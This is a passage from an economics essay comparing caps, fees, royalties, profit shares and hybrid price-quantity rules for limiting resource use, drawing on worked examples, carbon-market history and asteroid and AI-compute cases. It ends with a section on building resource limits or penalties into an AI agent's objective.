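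If costs are flat and nobody can measure the stock, neither simple rule works well. In the example, a quota of 10 would guarantee that at least 50 units remained. But if the stock started at 140, the season would end with 130 units, 80 of which were worth taking.

Groundwater passes the cost test only weakly, because pumping costs rise only slightly as the water table falls. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 60% pump efficiency, lifting a cubic metre of water one metre further costs about a twentieth of a cent. A fee set one cent per cubic metre too low could therefore let the water table fall about 20 metres too far. Costs jump when a well runs dry and its owner has to drill deeper. A data centre that needs the water for cooling might easily afford that, but a neighbouring farm might not. Monitoring wells can measure the water level directly, so a rule that stops pumping at a set depth looks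 safer than either a fee or a fixed yearly quota.

Setting a fee is harder for minerals in space. Within one asteroid, costs probably rise as miners exhaust the richest and loosest material. But miners can then move to another asteroid, so the cost of mining across the whole region may stay nearly flat until few asteroids are left within reach. Better machines also lower costs while the stock shrinks. In the fishing example, if the cost of each unit fell by $20, a fee meant to leave 50 units would leave only 30, and minerals, unlike fish, do not grow back.

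Nobody can reliably measure the metal inside an asteroid before mining it, so a quota in tonnes is hard to set. Counting asteroids is easier, and a treaty could require miners to report each one they start mining. A limit on the number of asteroids they may mine would not require an estimate of the metal, and it would keep the rest untouched even if mining became very cheap.

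## Taking a share of the proceeds instead of a fixed charge

A limit on how many asteroids companies may mine does not determine who gains from the metal. A fixed charge would pay everyone else the same amount per tonne however valuable the metal turned out to be, while a share of the proceeds would rise and fall with the company's earnings.

A rule on resource use can reduce that use, and it can divide the gains from the use that remains. A cap reduces use but leaves the gains with whoever uses the resource, while a charge does some of both. Whether taking a share of the proceeds reduces use depends on how the rule-maker defines the proceeds.

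### A share of net profit

A net share is a fraction of the taker's profit, which is proceeds minus all the costs of getting the resource. It does not change how much the taker wants to use. If one plan earns $3,000 and another $2,800, half of the first is still more than half of the second. In the steep-harm example, a 50% net share would transfer $2,500 of the taker's $5,000 gain to others, but the taker would still use 100 units and do $17,000 of harm.

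Boadway and Keen (2014), in *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources*, show that this holds over the whole life of a mine or oil field. If a government taxes all cash flows at a constant rate, the firm invests, extracts and closes down just as it would without the tax. If the rate changed, firms would move profits into low-tax years. The government must also bear its share of losses, so a 50% tax means paying half the cost of a dry well. Boadway and Keen think Norway may be the only country that fully refunds exploration losses, although letting firms carry losses forward with interest can have the same effect.

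Since a net share does not change the quantity, its rate can in principle be very high. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that governments could tax pure rents, the returns beyond what an owner needs to make an activity worthwhile, at close to 100%. They list orbital slots and rare earth deposits among the resources that may yield such rents. But companies can find more deposits by searching, and a heavy tax on what they find would discourage the search.

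### A share of gross proceeds

A gross share, or royalty, is a fraction of proceeds before costs. The taker keeps only part of what another unit brings in but pays the whole cost of extracting it. If the royalty rate is s and extraction costs c dollars per unit, the taker stops where:

(1 − s) × marginal value = c, so marginal value = c/(1 − s)

A 50% royalty therefore has the same effect on quantity as doubling the extraction cost.

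Suppose marginal value is a − q, this time before subtracting the extraction cost of $20 per unit. With no rule, the taker uses a − 20 units. A fee of $20 per unit and a royalty of 50% each raise the effective cost to $40 per unit, so the taker uses a − 40 units under either one. The table compares the revenue from the fee, the royalty and a 50% net share.

| Value of the first unit (a) | Quantity under the fee or royalty | Fee collects | Royalty collects | Quantity under the net share | Net share collects |
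|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | $200 | $225 | 30 | $225 |
| $100 | 60 | $1,200 | $2,100 | 80 | $1,600 |
| $200 | 160 | $3,200 | $9,600 | 180 | $8,100 |

When value is high, the fee brings in more only because the taker uses more units, while the royalty also captures part of each unit's higher value. But both lead to the same quantity at every value, so Weitzman's comparison of slopes applies to the royalty too, and wherever a cap is better than the fee, it is also better than the royalty.

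The fee and the royalty restrain use by different amounts if the cost of extraction changes. Suppose better machines cut that cost from $20 to $1, with a at $100. The taker would use 99 units with no rule, 79 under the fee and 98 under the royalty. The royalty would have to be about 95% to restrain use as much as the fee does. When extraction is nearly free, a royalty is almost the same as a net share. *The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent* (Cui and Hashimzade, 2019) makes a similar point about online advertising, where showing one more advertisement costs almost nothing, so revenue roughly equals gross profit.

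A royalty can still stop a project from starting, because it does not account for the initial investment. If the taker in the example (with *a* at $100 and extraction at $20) first needs $1,500 of equipment, it would make $300 under the fee and $850 under a net share that counts the equipment as a cost. Under the royalty it would lose $600, so it would not start the project.

Boadway and Keen also find that royalties make firms close down too early. A unit worth $30 that costs $20 to extract stays in the ground under a 50% royalty, because the firm would keep only $15. They count this as a loss, but their analysis leaves out harm to others. If extracting that unit would do more than $10 of harm to other people, it should stay in the ground.

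Boadway and Keen do find a use for royalties when a firm's licence ends before the deposit runs out. Such a firm has little reason to care what is left in the ground, so it extracts too fast. A royalty per tonne equal to the future value of leaving that tonne in the ground corrects this, though it is really a charge rather than a share of the proceeds. A government could instead dictate the rate of extraction. Boadway and Keen note that choosing between the two is again Weitzman's choice between prices and quantities, and that they knew of no study comparing them for mining or oil.

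### A share in kind

A rule-maker can also take a share of the resource itself. Many oil-producing countries do this through production-sharing contracts. Under these contracts, the state keeps ownership of the oil and a company develops it at its own risk, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Analysis of Resource Industries*. IGF's *Designing and Implementing Production Sharing Contracts for the Mining Sector* (2022) explains that the company first keeps enough output to cover its costs ("cost oil") and then divides the rest ("profit oil") with the government by an agreed formula. This amounts to a net share, so the government still has to check costs and put a price on the oil that repays them.

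A gross share in kind, such as a tenth of all metal mined or of all computing hours, can be collected without knowing prices or costs, but it can increase total use. If a is $100, the taker in the example uses 80 units when there is no rule. If it must hand over half of what it extracts, each unit it keeps costs $40, so it wants to keep 60 and must extract 120. Others receive the other 60 units, which may be worth a lot to them, but any harm from extraction grows. If a is $50, the same rule reduces extraction from 30 units to 20.

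### Who bears the risk

If a government auctions a resource for cash in advance, the buyer bears all the risk about its value. A royalty splits the risk about proceeds but leaves the buyer with the risk about costs. A share of proceeds net of costs, with full refunds, splits both risks. Boadway and Keen show that the government's share should rise with the resource's price if the government is less risk-averse than the buyer, and fall if it is more risk-averse. A state that depends on the revenue may therefore prefer a steadier payment.

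Shares in a company work much like a net share. Korinek and Lockwood see public stakes in AI companies as insurance, since they pay little if AI stalls and a lot if it transforms the economy. The stock-based tax described in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* would create such a stake. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare spreading ownership of capital with taxing its income and paying everyone an equal dividend. Both policies can produce the same after-tax incomes. They speculate that the tax would work less well in practice, because owners would have reasons to move their capital abroad, hide its value or lobby for smaller payments.

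Governments often combine a royalty with an auction, but bidders offer less to allow for the royalties they will owe later. Boadway and Keen cite an estimate that when Alberta raised its oil and gas royalties in 2007, companies cut their bids for new leases by almost as much as the increase would have brought in.

Letting bidders choose the royalty can also reduce the seller's revenue. In Louisiana, companies competing for state oil leases bid both a cash payment and a royalty rate. *Multidimensional Auctions of Contracts* (Kong, Perrigne and Vuong, 2022) analyses 568 of these auctions and estimates that the state would have earned more by fixing the royalty and taking bids in cash alone. A company that expects little oil, or may never drill, gives up little by promising a high royalty. In one of the paper's examples, a company bids $820 an acre and a 25% royalty. With the royalty fixed at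 23%, it would have bid $940. The higher royalty adds only about $60 an acre to the state's expected receipts, leaving the state about $60 an acre worse off. A bidder for an asteroid could similarly promise 90% of the proceeds from a mine it had no firm plans to build.

### Padded costs and understated proceeds

A net share gives the taker a reason to exaggerate its costs, and Boadway and Keen expect this to be easier than hiding revenue. Suppose a company that owes 50% of its profit can report 20% more cost than it pays. Each dollar it spends then reduces its payment by 60 cents, so the dollar costs it only 40 cents, while each dollar of proceeds still brings it 50 cents. With a at $100, it uses 84 units, four more than it would with no rule. Some profit taxes also reward real overspending, known in the industry as "gold-plating", by letting firms carry costs forward at a generous rate of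 interest.

Adding a 10% royalty would bring the company back to 80 units, because it would then keep 40 cents of each dollar of proceeds as well. Governments could not calculate this correction for every firm, since they would have to know how much each one exaggerates. Boadway and Keen nevertheless see a case for combining a royalty with a profit tax. Kong and colleagues explain that Louisiana charges its royalty on revenue alone because taking a share of profit would require monitoring costs closely.

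Proceeds are hard to measure when a company sells to itself. Iceland's fishing fee is meant to give the state 33% of profits, according to FiskerForum. But fishing companies sell most of the catch to processing plants under the same ownership, and the government found that these sales were not at market prices, as WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports. Since November 2025, the law has valued cod and haddock at Icelandic fish-market prices, and herring, mackerel and blue whiting at Norwegian ones. For the 2026 fee, the Directorate of Fisheries' *Calculation of average price of the fisheries resource rent* (2025) lists cod at 447.72 krónur per kilogram. The vessel operators' federation objects that auction prices inflate its members' fishing revenue, and that combining fishing with processing is what makes the industry so valuable.

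### When an AI uses the resource itself

An AI that turns an asteroid's metal into its own computers sells nothing, so it has no proceeds in the ordinary sense. Cui and Hashimzade argue that profit taxes based on payments erode when a foreign business uses local resources that have no market price and pays nobody for them. They expect taxes on revenue to erode less, but an AI with no revenue would escape those too.

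A rule-maker could follow Iceland and use a market price, which for compute might be the rent charged for similar chips elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues suggest that the price of AI services is easier to manipulate than the rent on capital, which is a reason to value the chips rather than the model's output.

However, calculating the share from a reference price turns it into a charge per unit. If the rule-maker assumes that each unit of metal yields $30 of profit and takes a third, the AI owes $10 a unit whatever it actually gains. The payment changes with the market price, but it doesn't rise if a discovery makes the metal ten times as valuable to the AI alone. Taking a share of the metal itself avoids this problem if other people can use it.

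The government could also take a share of everything the AI owns. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI that owns all the economy's capital and spends part of its output on its own goals. The government cannot tax that spending, which does nothing for people. It takes a fraction of what remains, and the AI reinvests the rest. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best fraction depends only on how much people value the future. It is 4% if people value next year's wellbeing at 96% of this year's. With a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, it is about 11%.

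This kind of share restrains the AI over time by slowing the growth of its capital. If that capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, a 4% share slows its growth to about 15%, and an 11% share to about 7%. The share does not stop the AI from using up a particular resource this year.

### When to pair a share with a cap

A share needs to be combined with a cap when use does serious harm and the share would do little to limit that use. This applies to any net share, to a royalty where extraction is cheap, and to a share in kind that might increase extraction. Iceland uses both a cap and a share. The Directorate of Fisheries' *Quota Allocation for herring* (2025) records 97,889 tons of herring quota divided among the fleet, and the fee then takes part of the profit.

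In the steep-harm example, a cap of 20 units gives the taker $1,800 and costs others $1,000. Adding a 60% net share would pay them $1,080, slightly more than they lose. The taker would still use all 20 units, because it keeps 40% of the profit on each one. A fee of $54 per unit would also raise $1,080. But if an advance in AI unexpectedly increased marginal value to 1,000 − q, the share would raise $11,880, while the fee would still raise $1,080.

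Under a cap, a royalty may work just as well, without auditing costs. Suppose the cap is 50 units in the example where a is $100 and extraction costs $20 per unit. The last unit is worth $50, so a taker paying a 50% royalty keeps $25, which is more than the extraction cost, and uses its full allowance. A 70% royalty would leave only $15, and the taker would stop at about 33 units. The royalty must also leave enough to repay the initial investment.

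Combining a cap with a share of the proceeds gives the government a financial interest in a looser cap. If it raised the cap in the steep-harm example from 20 units to 100, its 60% share would nearly triple to $3,000, while the harm would grow seventeenfold. The body that sets the cap should therefore not depend on the share for its budget.

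## Combining a cap with a charge and revising both

In the steep-harm example, a cap of 20 units is 2.5 units too low after good news about value and 2.5 units too high after bad news. If permits are tradable, their price rises from the expected $80 to $90 after good news and falls to $70 after bad news, so the price indicates whether the cap is too low or too high. A rule that adjusts the number of permits in response to their price can therefore do better than either a fixed cap or a fixed charge.

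### A cap with a price ceiling and a price floor

The economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed such a rule in 1976. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) describe its simplest version in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*. The regulator issues tradable licences to pollute, charges firms a fixed penalty for each unit of pollution beyond what their licences allow, and pays them a smaller fixed subsidy for each unused licence. No firm would pay more for a licence than the penalty or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the penalty sets a ceiling on the licence price and the subsidy sets a floor.

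Suppose the rule-maker in the steep-harm example issues 20 permits, with a price ceiling of $87.50 and a floor of $72.50. After good news, the twentieth unit is worth $90, so the taker buys 2.5 more permits at the ceiling and stops at 22.5 units, where another unit is worth $87.50. After bad news, the twentieth unit is worth $70, so the taker gives up 2.5 permits at the floor and stops at 17.5 units. Both quantities are ideal. Expected welfare is $812.50, compared with $800 under the cap alone and $700 under the charge alone.

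Two prices are enough here because only two shocks are possible. If the shock could instead be anything between −10 and +10 with equal probability, the best ceiling would be $86 and the best floor $74. The table shows how far each rule falls short of the ideal on average in that case.

| Rule | Average loss from the ideal |
|---|---|
| Charge of $80 | $37.50 |
| Cap of 20 | $4.17 |
| Cap of 20 with a ceiling of $86 and a floor of $74 | $1.50 |

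The ceiling and floor remove nearly two thirds of the cap's loss. Some loss remains because use doesn't respond while the price is between $74 and $86, and responds too much once it reaches either limit.

When marginal harm rises gently and the two shocks are the original ones, the best ceiling is $38 and the best floor is $34, so close that the rule is almost a charge. If marginal harm is flat, a charge does as well as any mixture. This may be why *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, an early simulation of climate policy, found little benefit from mixing. The best tax gained $337 billion and the best permit system $69 billion, while the best combination gained only slightly more than the tax.

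Kennedy and colleagues point out that to set the price ceiling and floor, the regulator must know how costs are distributed when the permit price is at the ceiling, at the floor and in between. A floor can be expensive if firms received their permits free, because the government then has to buy permits back. A government that auctions permits can instead refuse to sell below the floor.

### A charge that rises with use

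Adding price steps brings the rule closer to the ideal, and with enough steps it becomes a charge that rises smoothly with use. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that a regulator facing a single firm should make the charge on each unit equal to the harm that unit does. In the steep-harm example, the charge would be 20 + 3q dollars, rising from $20 to $80 at the twentieth unit.

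Under the rising charge, the taker stops when another unit is worth less to it than the charge, which equals the harm that unit does. Stopping there maximizes welfare after any shock to value, however large. When marginal value unexpectedly rose to 1,000 − q, the flat $80 charge led to a net loss of about $791,000. With the rising charge, the taker stops at 245 units and welfare is about $120,000.

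To set this charge, the rule-maker needs to know how harm rises with use, but not how much the taker values the resource. Kaplow and Shavell note that the best flat charge and the best cap both require more information. If harm is uncertain but unrelated to value, the rule-maker can use expected harm. It must also know whose use does the harm, since Kang finds that without that knowledge, a ceiling on each user can have the best guarantee of any schedule. Kaplow and Shavell see no good reason for Weitzman's restriction to a single fixed price, since people already pay income tax on a rising schedule.

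In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), Weitzman had already looked for the best payment rule when each firm's payment depends only on its own output. The best rule combines a price with a penalty for missing a target. In the example, the taker would pay $80 per unit plus a penalty of 1.5 × (q − 20)² dollars. The charge on the next unit is then 80 + 3(q − 20), which equals 20 + 3q, as before.

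The number 3 is the weight on the target. A weight of zero would give a flat charge, and a very large weight would amount to a cap. Weitzman shows that the weight should be larger if harm tends to be high when value is high. Let φ again be the change in marginal harm for each $1 change in marginal value. For a single taker, Weitzman's formula becomes:

weight = (d + φb)/(1 − φ)

With b = 1 and d = 3, the weight is 3 when φ = 0 and 7 when φ = 0.5. As φ approaches 1, the weight grows without limit and the rule becomes a cap. This matches the earlier asteroid example, where φ was 1 and a cap gave the ideal result.

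### Rising charges with several takers

A rising charge is harder to apply to several takers, because the harm from one taker's next unit depends on how much the others take. Weitzman thought it might be unacceptable to make a firm's payment depend on actions it can't control, so the 1978 rule gives each firm its own target and schedule.

In the earlier example with two firms and independent shocks, each firm would have a target of 10 units and pay 80 + 3(q − 10) dollars for the next unit. It would take 12 units after good news and 8 after bad news. The table compares this with the other rules.

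| Rule for the two firms | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Flat charge of $80 | $775 |
| Separate limits of 10 units | $800 |
| Separate rising charges | $820 |
| 20 tradable permits | $825 |
| 20 tradable permits with a ceiling of $87.50 and a floor of $72.50 | $831.25 |

The last rule achieves the highest possible welfare. Trading moves units to the firm that values them more, and the ceiling and floor adjust the total when both firms have the same shock. Separate rising charges only partly shift units to the firm that values them more. If one firm has good news and the other bad news, the first stops at a unit worth $86 and the second at a unit worth $74, so moving a unit from the second to the first would still create value.

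Kennedy and colleagues study a simpler rule that applies the same schedule of rising charges to every firm. Large firms then face a higher charge on their last unit than small ones, even if their units do the same harm. The best common schedule is therefore flatter when the regulator knows that firms differ in size. It is steeper when more of the regulator's uncertainty is about industry-wide shocks. A common schedule would also give a large AI company an incentive to split its data centres among subsidiaries, each paying the lower rates.

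Kaplow and Shavell prefer to charge every firm for the marginal harm at the industry's total use. Firms would learn the exact charge only at the end of each period, but Kaplow and Shavell expect them to become good at predicting it, as they already predict the prices of their supplies.

An auction can avoid this delay. *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets* (Burtraw, Holt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the rule-maker publish a schedule of how many permits it will sell at each price. The bids then determine both the price and the number of permits sold. In laboratory auctions with groups of 12 people bidding over 30 rounds, this kind of schedule made prices less volatile.

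The auction gives the right result only if bids are close to what the permits are worth. Burtraw and colleagues expect this to be roughly true in competitive auctions. It may not be true of compute, where three or four large developers could each bid low to bring the price down.

### Where a hard limit belongs

A price ceiling is unsafe near a catastrophic threshold because the rule-maker has promised to sell as many permits as takers want at that price. In the earlier example, where using more than 50 units does $10,000 of harm, a cap of 50 is safe on its own. If the rule-maker added a ceiling of $55, the taker would buy five more permits after good news and cross the threshold. A ceiling of $60 would keep use at 50 after a $10 shock, but not after a $15 one.

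A price ceiling can do great damage even without a threshold. If harm is steep and marginal value unexpectedly rises to 1,000 − q, a ceiling of $87.50 per unit would let the taker use about 912 units, for a net loss of about $771,000. The cap alone would have prevented this, but the ceiling lets the taker exceed the cap when demand is highest.

The rule-maker can solve this problem by limiting the number of permits it sells at the ceiling price. Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, call this limited supply an allowance reserve. With a threshold at 50, for example, the rule-maker could issue 40 permits, keep 10 to sell at the ceiling price, and issue no more. Once the reserve ran out, the price could rise above the ceiling. The hard limit should be below the threshold but high enough for prices to guide ordinary use. A government could combine a tax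 on compute with a cap in this way.

A hard limit guarantees safety only if the rule-maker knows where the threshold is and can limit the cause of the harm directly. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, simulated a climate in which warming does little damage up to three degrees Celsius but destroys the economy above four. A cap on emissions does not fix the temperature, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. The cap, like a tax, therefore has to be stricter than will turn out to be necessary in most cases. Limits on compute have a similar problem, because better algorithms can do more with the same amount of compute.

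In Pizer's simulation, the best tax and the best cap each gained more than $34 trillion by avoiding catastrophe. The cap gained over $600 billion more than the tax, but across a range of damage curves it was never more than 10% better. When the danger was catastrophic, having a strict enough rule therefore mattered far more than choosing between a tax and a cap. With the gentler damage curve common in climate models, the best tax gained $138 billion and the best cap $20 billion. For all these figures, Pizer assumed that the regulator knows where the threshold is and that emissions fall sharply at no cost after 2060.

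### What happened when forecasts failed

In 1994, the air regulator for the Los Angeles area opened RECLAIM, a market in pollution credits. The regulator issued plenty of credits at first and reduced the number each year. Credits stayed cheap for years, and few plants installed pollution controls. When California's electricity crisis began in 2000, gas-fired power stations ran much more than expected. Credits to emit a ton of nitrogen oxides in 2000 sold for an average of about $4,300 in 1999 and about $45,000 in 2000.

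RECLAIM had no automatic price ceiling. In May 2001, the regulator took large power stations out of the market and let them pay $15,000 for each ton of excess emissions, in effect an improvised ceiling. An earlier warning sign was that companies were not building the equipment they would need to comply, even though the cap was about to fall below actual emissions.

The European Union's carbon market, by contrast, had too many permits. In April 2006, a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €30. The first audited figures then showed that 2005 emissions had been about 4% below the number of permits, and the price more than halved within weeks. Firms couldn't save these permits for use after 2007, so the permits were almost worthless by the end of that year.

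A later surplus of permits led the EU to create a reserve, which began operating in 2019. When firms have saved more than a set number of permits, the EU withholds some from auction and places them in the reserve. Since 2023, it has also cancelled some of the permits in the reserve when there are too many. These rules depend on the number of saved permits, not their price, so they don't provide a price floor.

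A price floor did limit the damage in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States. Burtraw and colleagues report that natural gas cost nearly $14 per million British thermal units in 2005, when the states agreed to start the market, but only $3 in 2009, its first year. Cheap gas replaced coal and emissions fell, leaving far more permits than power stations needed. So 11 auctions in a row, from mid-2010 to early 2013, closed at the price floor. The states then cancelled the unsold permits and halved the number they issued each year.

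When the forecast behind a carbon tax is wrong, emissions differ from what the government expected. Switzerland introduced a levy on heating fuels in 2008 at 12 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide and raised it to 36 francs in 2010. The government wanted emissions from these fuels to be 21% below their 1990 level by 2012, but they had fallen by less than 18%. This shortfall triggered a rise to 60 francs in 2014. Further missed targets brought the levy to 120 francs by 2022.

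### Learning from prices and quantities

Kaplow and Shavell argue that a regulator learns more from a tax than from fixed limits on individual firms, because firms under limits use their allowances and reveal nothing about their costs. With tradable permits, the regulator can infer costs from the permit price. In the steep-harm example, a taker who gets good news takes 30 units at a charge of $80, or pays $90 for a permit under a cap of 20. Either response gives the regulator a point on the same marginal value line, 110 − q.

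Burtraw and colleagues think that a price provides this information sooner. Permit prices can change as soon as firms expect costs to change, while emissions may take years to respond to a tax because firms have to replace equipment. By then, the information may be out of date. But if a few firms can influence the price, it may be misleading, and the quantity taken may be easier to trust.

### Revising a charge or a cap

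In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) propose a way to revise a charge without measuring harm. A public authority chooses a standard, such as a maximum level of sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and raises the charge until the air meets it. They admit that the standard is somewhat arbitrary, and they recommend this approach only where current pollution is clearly very harmful and feasible reductions would help a lot.

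If the standard in the steep-harm example is 20 units and the taker uses 40 at a charge of $60, the rule-maker raises the charge to $80. If good news later increases use to 30 units, the rule-maker raises the charge again, to $90. Use returns to 20 each time, so the charge works like a cap that takes effect slowly. With many takers, it still has a uniform charge's advantage over separate limits. Baumol and Oates cite a study of water pollution in which uniform charges would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

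A rule-maker that can measure harm might instead set each year's charge equal to the harm done by the last unit used the year before. Baumol and Oates warn that this process may never settle. If harm rises steeply with use and there is no charge, the taker uses 100 units, and the last one does $320 of harm. The next year's charge of $320 stops all use. The first unit would then do only $20 of harm, so the charge falls to $20 and use jumps to 80 units. The charge after that stops all use again, and the cycle repeats forever.

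When marginal harm rises gently, the same method works well. Use falls from 100 to 55 units, rises to about 66, and soon settles at 64. In general, use settles under this way of revising a charge if the marginal value curve is steeper than the marginal harm curve, which is also when Weitzman's formula favours a charge.

The opposite is true if the rule-maker revises a cap by issuing the number of permits at which marginal harm equals last year's permit price. With steep harm and good news, if last year's price was $90, the rule-maker issues about 23.3 permits, then about 22.2 the next year, and the number soon settles at the ideal 22.5. With gentle harm, the number swings more and more widely. The rule-maker can avoid such swings by making smaller changes. For example, when revising a charge with steep harm, it could move the charge a quarter of the way towards the current marginal harm,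 which would raise it from $60 to $80 in one step.

Frequent changes are expensive for takers. Baumol and Oates advise governments to warn firms about possible changes so that they can build flexible plants, although flexibility costs money. Weitzman argued in 1978 that a rule must last a while, because firms won't take compliance seriously if they expect it to change soon. A firm's true costs become known only after it has invested, and most investments are hard to reverse.

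Regulators can combine stability with revision by announcing a formula in advance, as the Swiss did for some of their increases. Under a published auction schedule, the number of permits similarly changes with the price while the rule stays the same. Without such a formula, each change needs new negotiations. Officials told Burtraw and colleagues that talks among the north-eastern states about reducing their cap had been "painful".

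### How expected revisions change behaviour today

A taker that expects its behaviour to affect the next rule has a reason to hide what it knows. Suppose its marginal value is $110 − q in each of two years, where q is the number of units it uses that year, and the charge starts at $80. If the taker uses more than 20 units in the first year, the rule-maker will raise the charge to $90 in the second.

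If the taker ignores this threat, it uses 30 units in the first year and 20 in the second, and keeps $450 and then $200 after paying the charge. If it limits itself to 20 units in the first year, it keeps $400 that year, but the charge stays at $80 and it keeps $450 in the second. It gains $200 overall by making the resource look less valuable than it is. Kaplow and Shavell expect this kind of strategic behaviour mainly when there are few firms. One taker among hundreds could hardly affect next year's charge, but the largest AI developer might be able to change it.

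Other revisions encourage takers to use more now. If a government plans to give out future permits in proportion to past use, each taker can secure a larger allowance by expanding before the cap begins. Announcing that a limit on satellites will start in five years could likewise encourage operators to launch more before then.

Takers that can save permits also respond before a new cap takes effect. Suppose marginal value is 100 − q in both years, and the rule-maker issues 20 permits this year and announces that it will issue only 10 next year. If takers can't save permits, the price is $80 this year and $90 next year. If they can, they save five and use 15 each year, and the price is $85 in both years (ignoring interest). The announcement therefore reduces this year's use by a quarter.

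Whether this early response helps depends on the reason for the change. If evidence shows that use is more harmful than expected in both years, an earlier reduction is desirable. If the new cap is a political mistake, saving permits spreads the mistake into a year when the cap was right. A charge can therefore do better in Pizer and Prest's model when political "noise" drives the updates. Weitzman objected in 2018 that their model relies on the strong assumption that firms and regulators correctly anticipate each other's behaviour.

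Burtraw and colleagues argue that a published auction schedule removes the charge's advantage. In their two-period analysis, the government uses a biased estimate of harm in the second period. A charge and a schedule based on that estimate give equal results in the second period, but the schedule does better in the first because it responds to costs immediately. Their proof assumes that the auction price equals firms' marginal costs, so it is less convincing for a market with few buyers.

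Saving and borrowing permits can also make use too uneven. Weitzman found in 2018 that flexible permits always rank between a fixed cap and a fixed charge if harm depends on use in each period separately. With steep harm and independent shocks over two periods, flexible permits do $100 worse than fixed caps, and a charge does $200 worse than fixed caps. If harm depends only on total use over both periods, flexible permits are always better than fixed caps, because moving use between periods does no extra harm.

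Weitzman suggests that flexible permits might be a sensible compromise for a regulator that doesn't know which slope is steeper. In the examples here, though, fixed caps are safer. They do at most $75 worse than the best of the three rules, when harm is gentle, while flexible permits do $100 worse when harm is steep.

Near a catastrophic threshold, the rule-maker should also limit how many saved permits takers can use at once. Otherwise, takers that receive 30 permits a year could save one year's permits and use 60 the next, even if using more than 50 in a year would cause a catastrophe.

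## Putting a limit or a penalty into an AI agent

The company that builds an AI agent can write a cap or a charge into the agent's own objective, without waiting for a government to impose one. Let U(q) be the score the agent gets from using q units of a resource. Under a cap of Q units, the agent's task is to:

maximise U(q), with q ≤ Q

A charge becomes a penalty of λ points per unit:

maximise U(q) − λq

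A penalty lowers the score of plans that use more of the resource. A limit and a penalty can lead the agent to use the same amount if the designer knows U exactly, but designers rarely do. A fixed penalty is often more sensitive to their mistakes, partly because an agent's score has no natural unit.

### When a penalty reproduces a cap

If each unit adds less to the score than the one before, some penalty will always produce the same quantity as the cap. In the steep-harm example, marginal value is 100 − q, now measured in points, so a cap of 20 units and a penalty of 80 points per unit both make the agent stop at 20. This 80 is the cap's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, which is the rate at which the agent's score would rise if the designer loosened the cap slightly.

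In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a general version of this result for convex problems, which here means problems with diminishing returns. They add that designers rarely know the right multiplier and that training large AI models is rarely a convex problem.

As with a charge, there may be no penalty that gets the agent to use an intermediate amount if each unit makes the next more valuable. For example, if U(q) = q² and 100 units are available, the agent takes all 100 at any penalty below 100 points per unit and none at a higher one. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a small problem built from sine and cosine curves, where any penalty weight below 1 has no effect on the solution and any weight above 1 pushes the limited quantity to zero.

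A plot of the agent's score against the quantity it uses shows why. If you stretch a string tightly over the top of the curve, a fixed penalty can only lead the agent to points where the curve touches the string, while a cap can stop it at any point on the curve.

### When the designer misjudges the objective

The simplest objectives give every unit the same value. Suppose the designer thinks each unit is worth about 10 points to the agent and sets a penalty of 10 points per unit. If each unit is worth 9.9 points, the agent would lose a tenth of a point on each one, so it takes none. If each is worth 10.1, it takes every unit available. With a cap of 20 units instead of a penalty, it takes 20 in both cases. A constant value per unit is the extreme form of the nearly flat marginal value that favoured a cap in Weitzman's formula. It could easily arise in AI, because a designer may reward an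 agent for each task it completes or each dollar it earns.

The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the scale of the score. If the designer doubles every score, the ranking of plans stays the same, so an agent under a cap behaves as before. But a penalty of 80 now counts for half as much. In the steep-harm example, marginal value becomes 200 − 2q, and the agent takes 60 units instead of 20. If the designer halves every score, the first unit is worth only 50 points and the agent takes nothing. Designers may rescale scores for reasons unrelated to resources, such as making training more stable. Under a cap of 20, the agent still takes 20 units if the curve changes shape, as long as more units would still raise the score.

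One remedy is to penalise only the units above Q. Suppose Q is 20, each unit is worth about 10 points, and the agent loses 20 points for every unit above Q. The agent then takes exactly 20 units, whether each is worth 9.9 or 10.1 points. The penalty only has to exceed the shadow price, not match it. It acts like the price ceiling in a permit market, so the agent will exceed the limit if a unit becomes worth more than 20 points.

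*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of penalty with a hard limit in simulated buildings. A controller ran the heating and ventilation to minimise energy costs and carbon emissions while keeping every zone within a comfortable temperature range. One version treated the range as a hard limit, so the limit was on discomfort rather than on resource use. The others used the same model of the building but incurred a penalty for each degree outside the range. The table shows each version's combined loss from discomfort, energy and carbon, in thousandths per step.

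| Rule | Loss in 30 training scenarios | Loss in 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight of 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight of 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight of 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight of 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The penalty weight of 10,000 did best in the training scenarios but was 3.9% worse than the hard limit in the new buildings, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. It was 11.6% worse in Phoenix and no different in Atlanta. A very high weight was safe everywhere but equivalent to the hard limit.

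When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with less weight on comfort, a penalty beat the hard limit by up to 28%. Keeping strictly to a limit is wasteful if doing so sacrifices more than the limit is worth.

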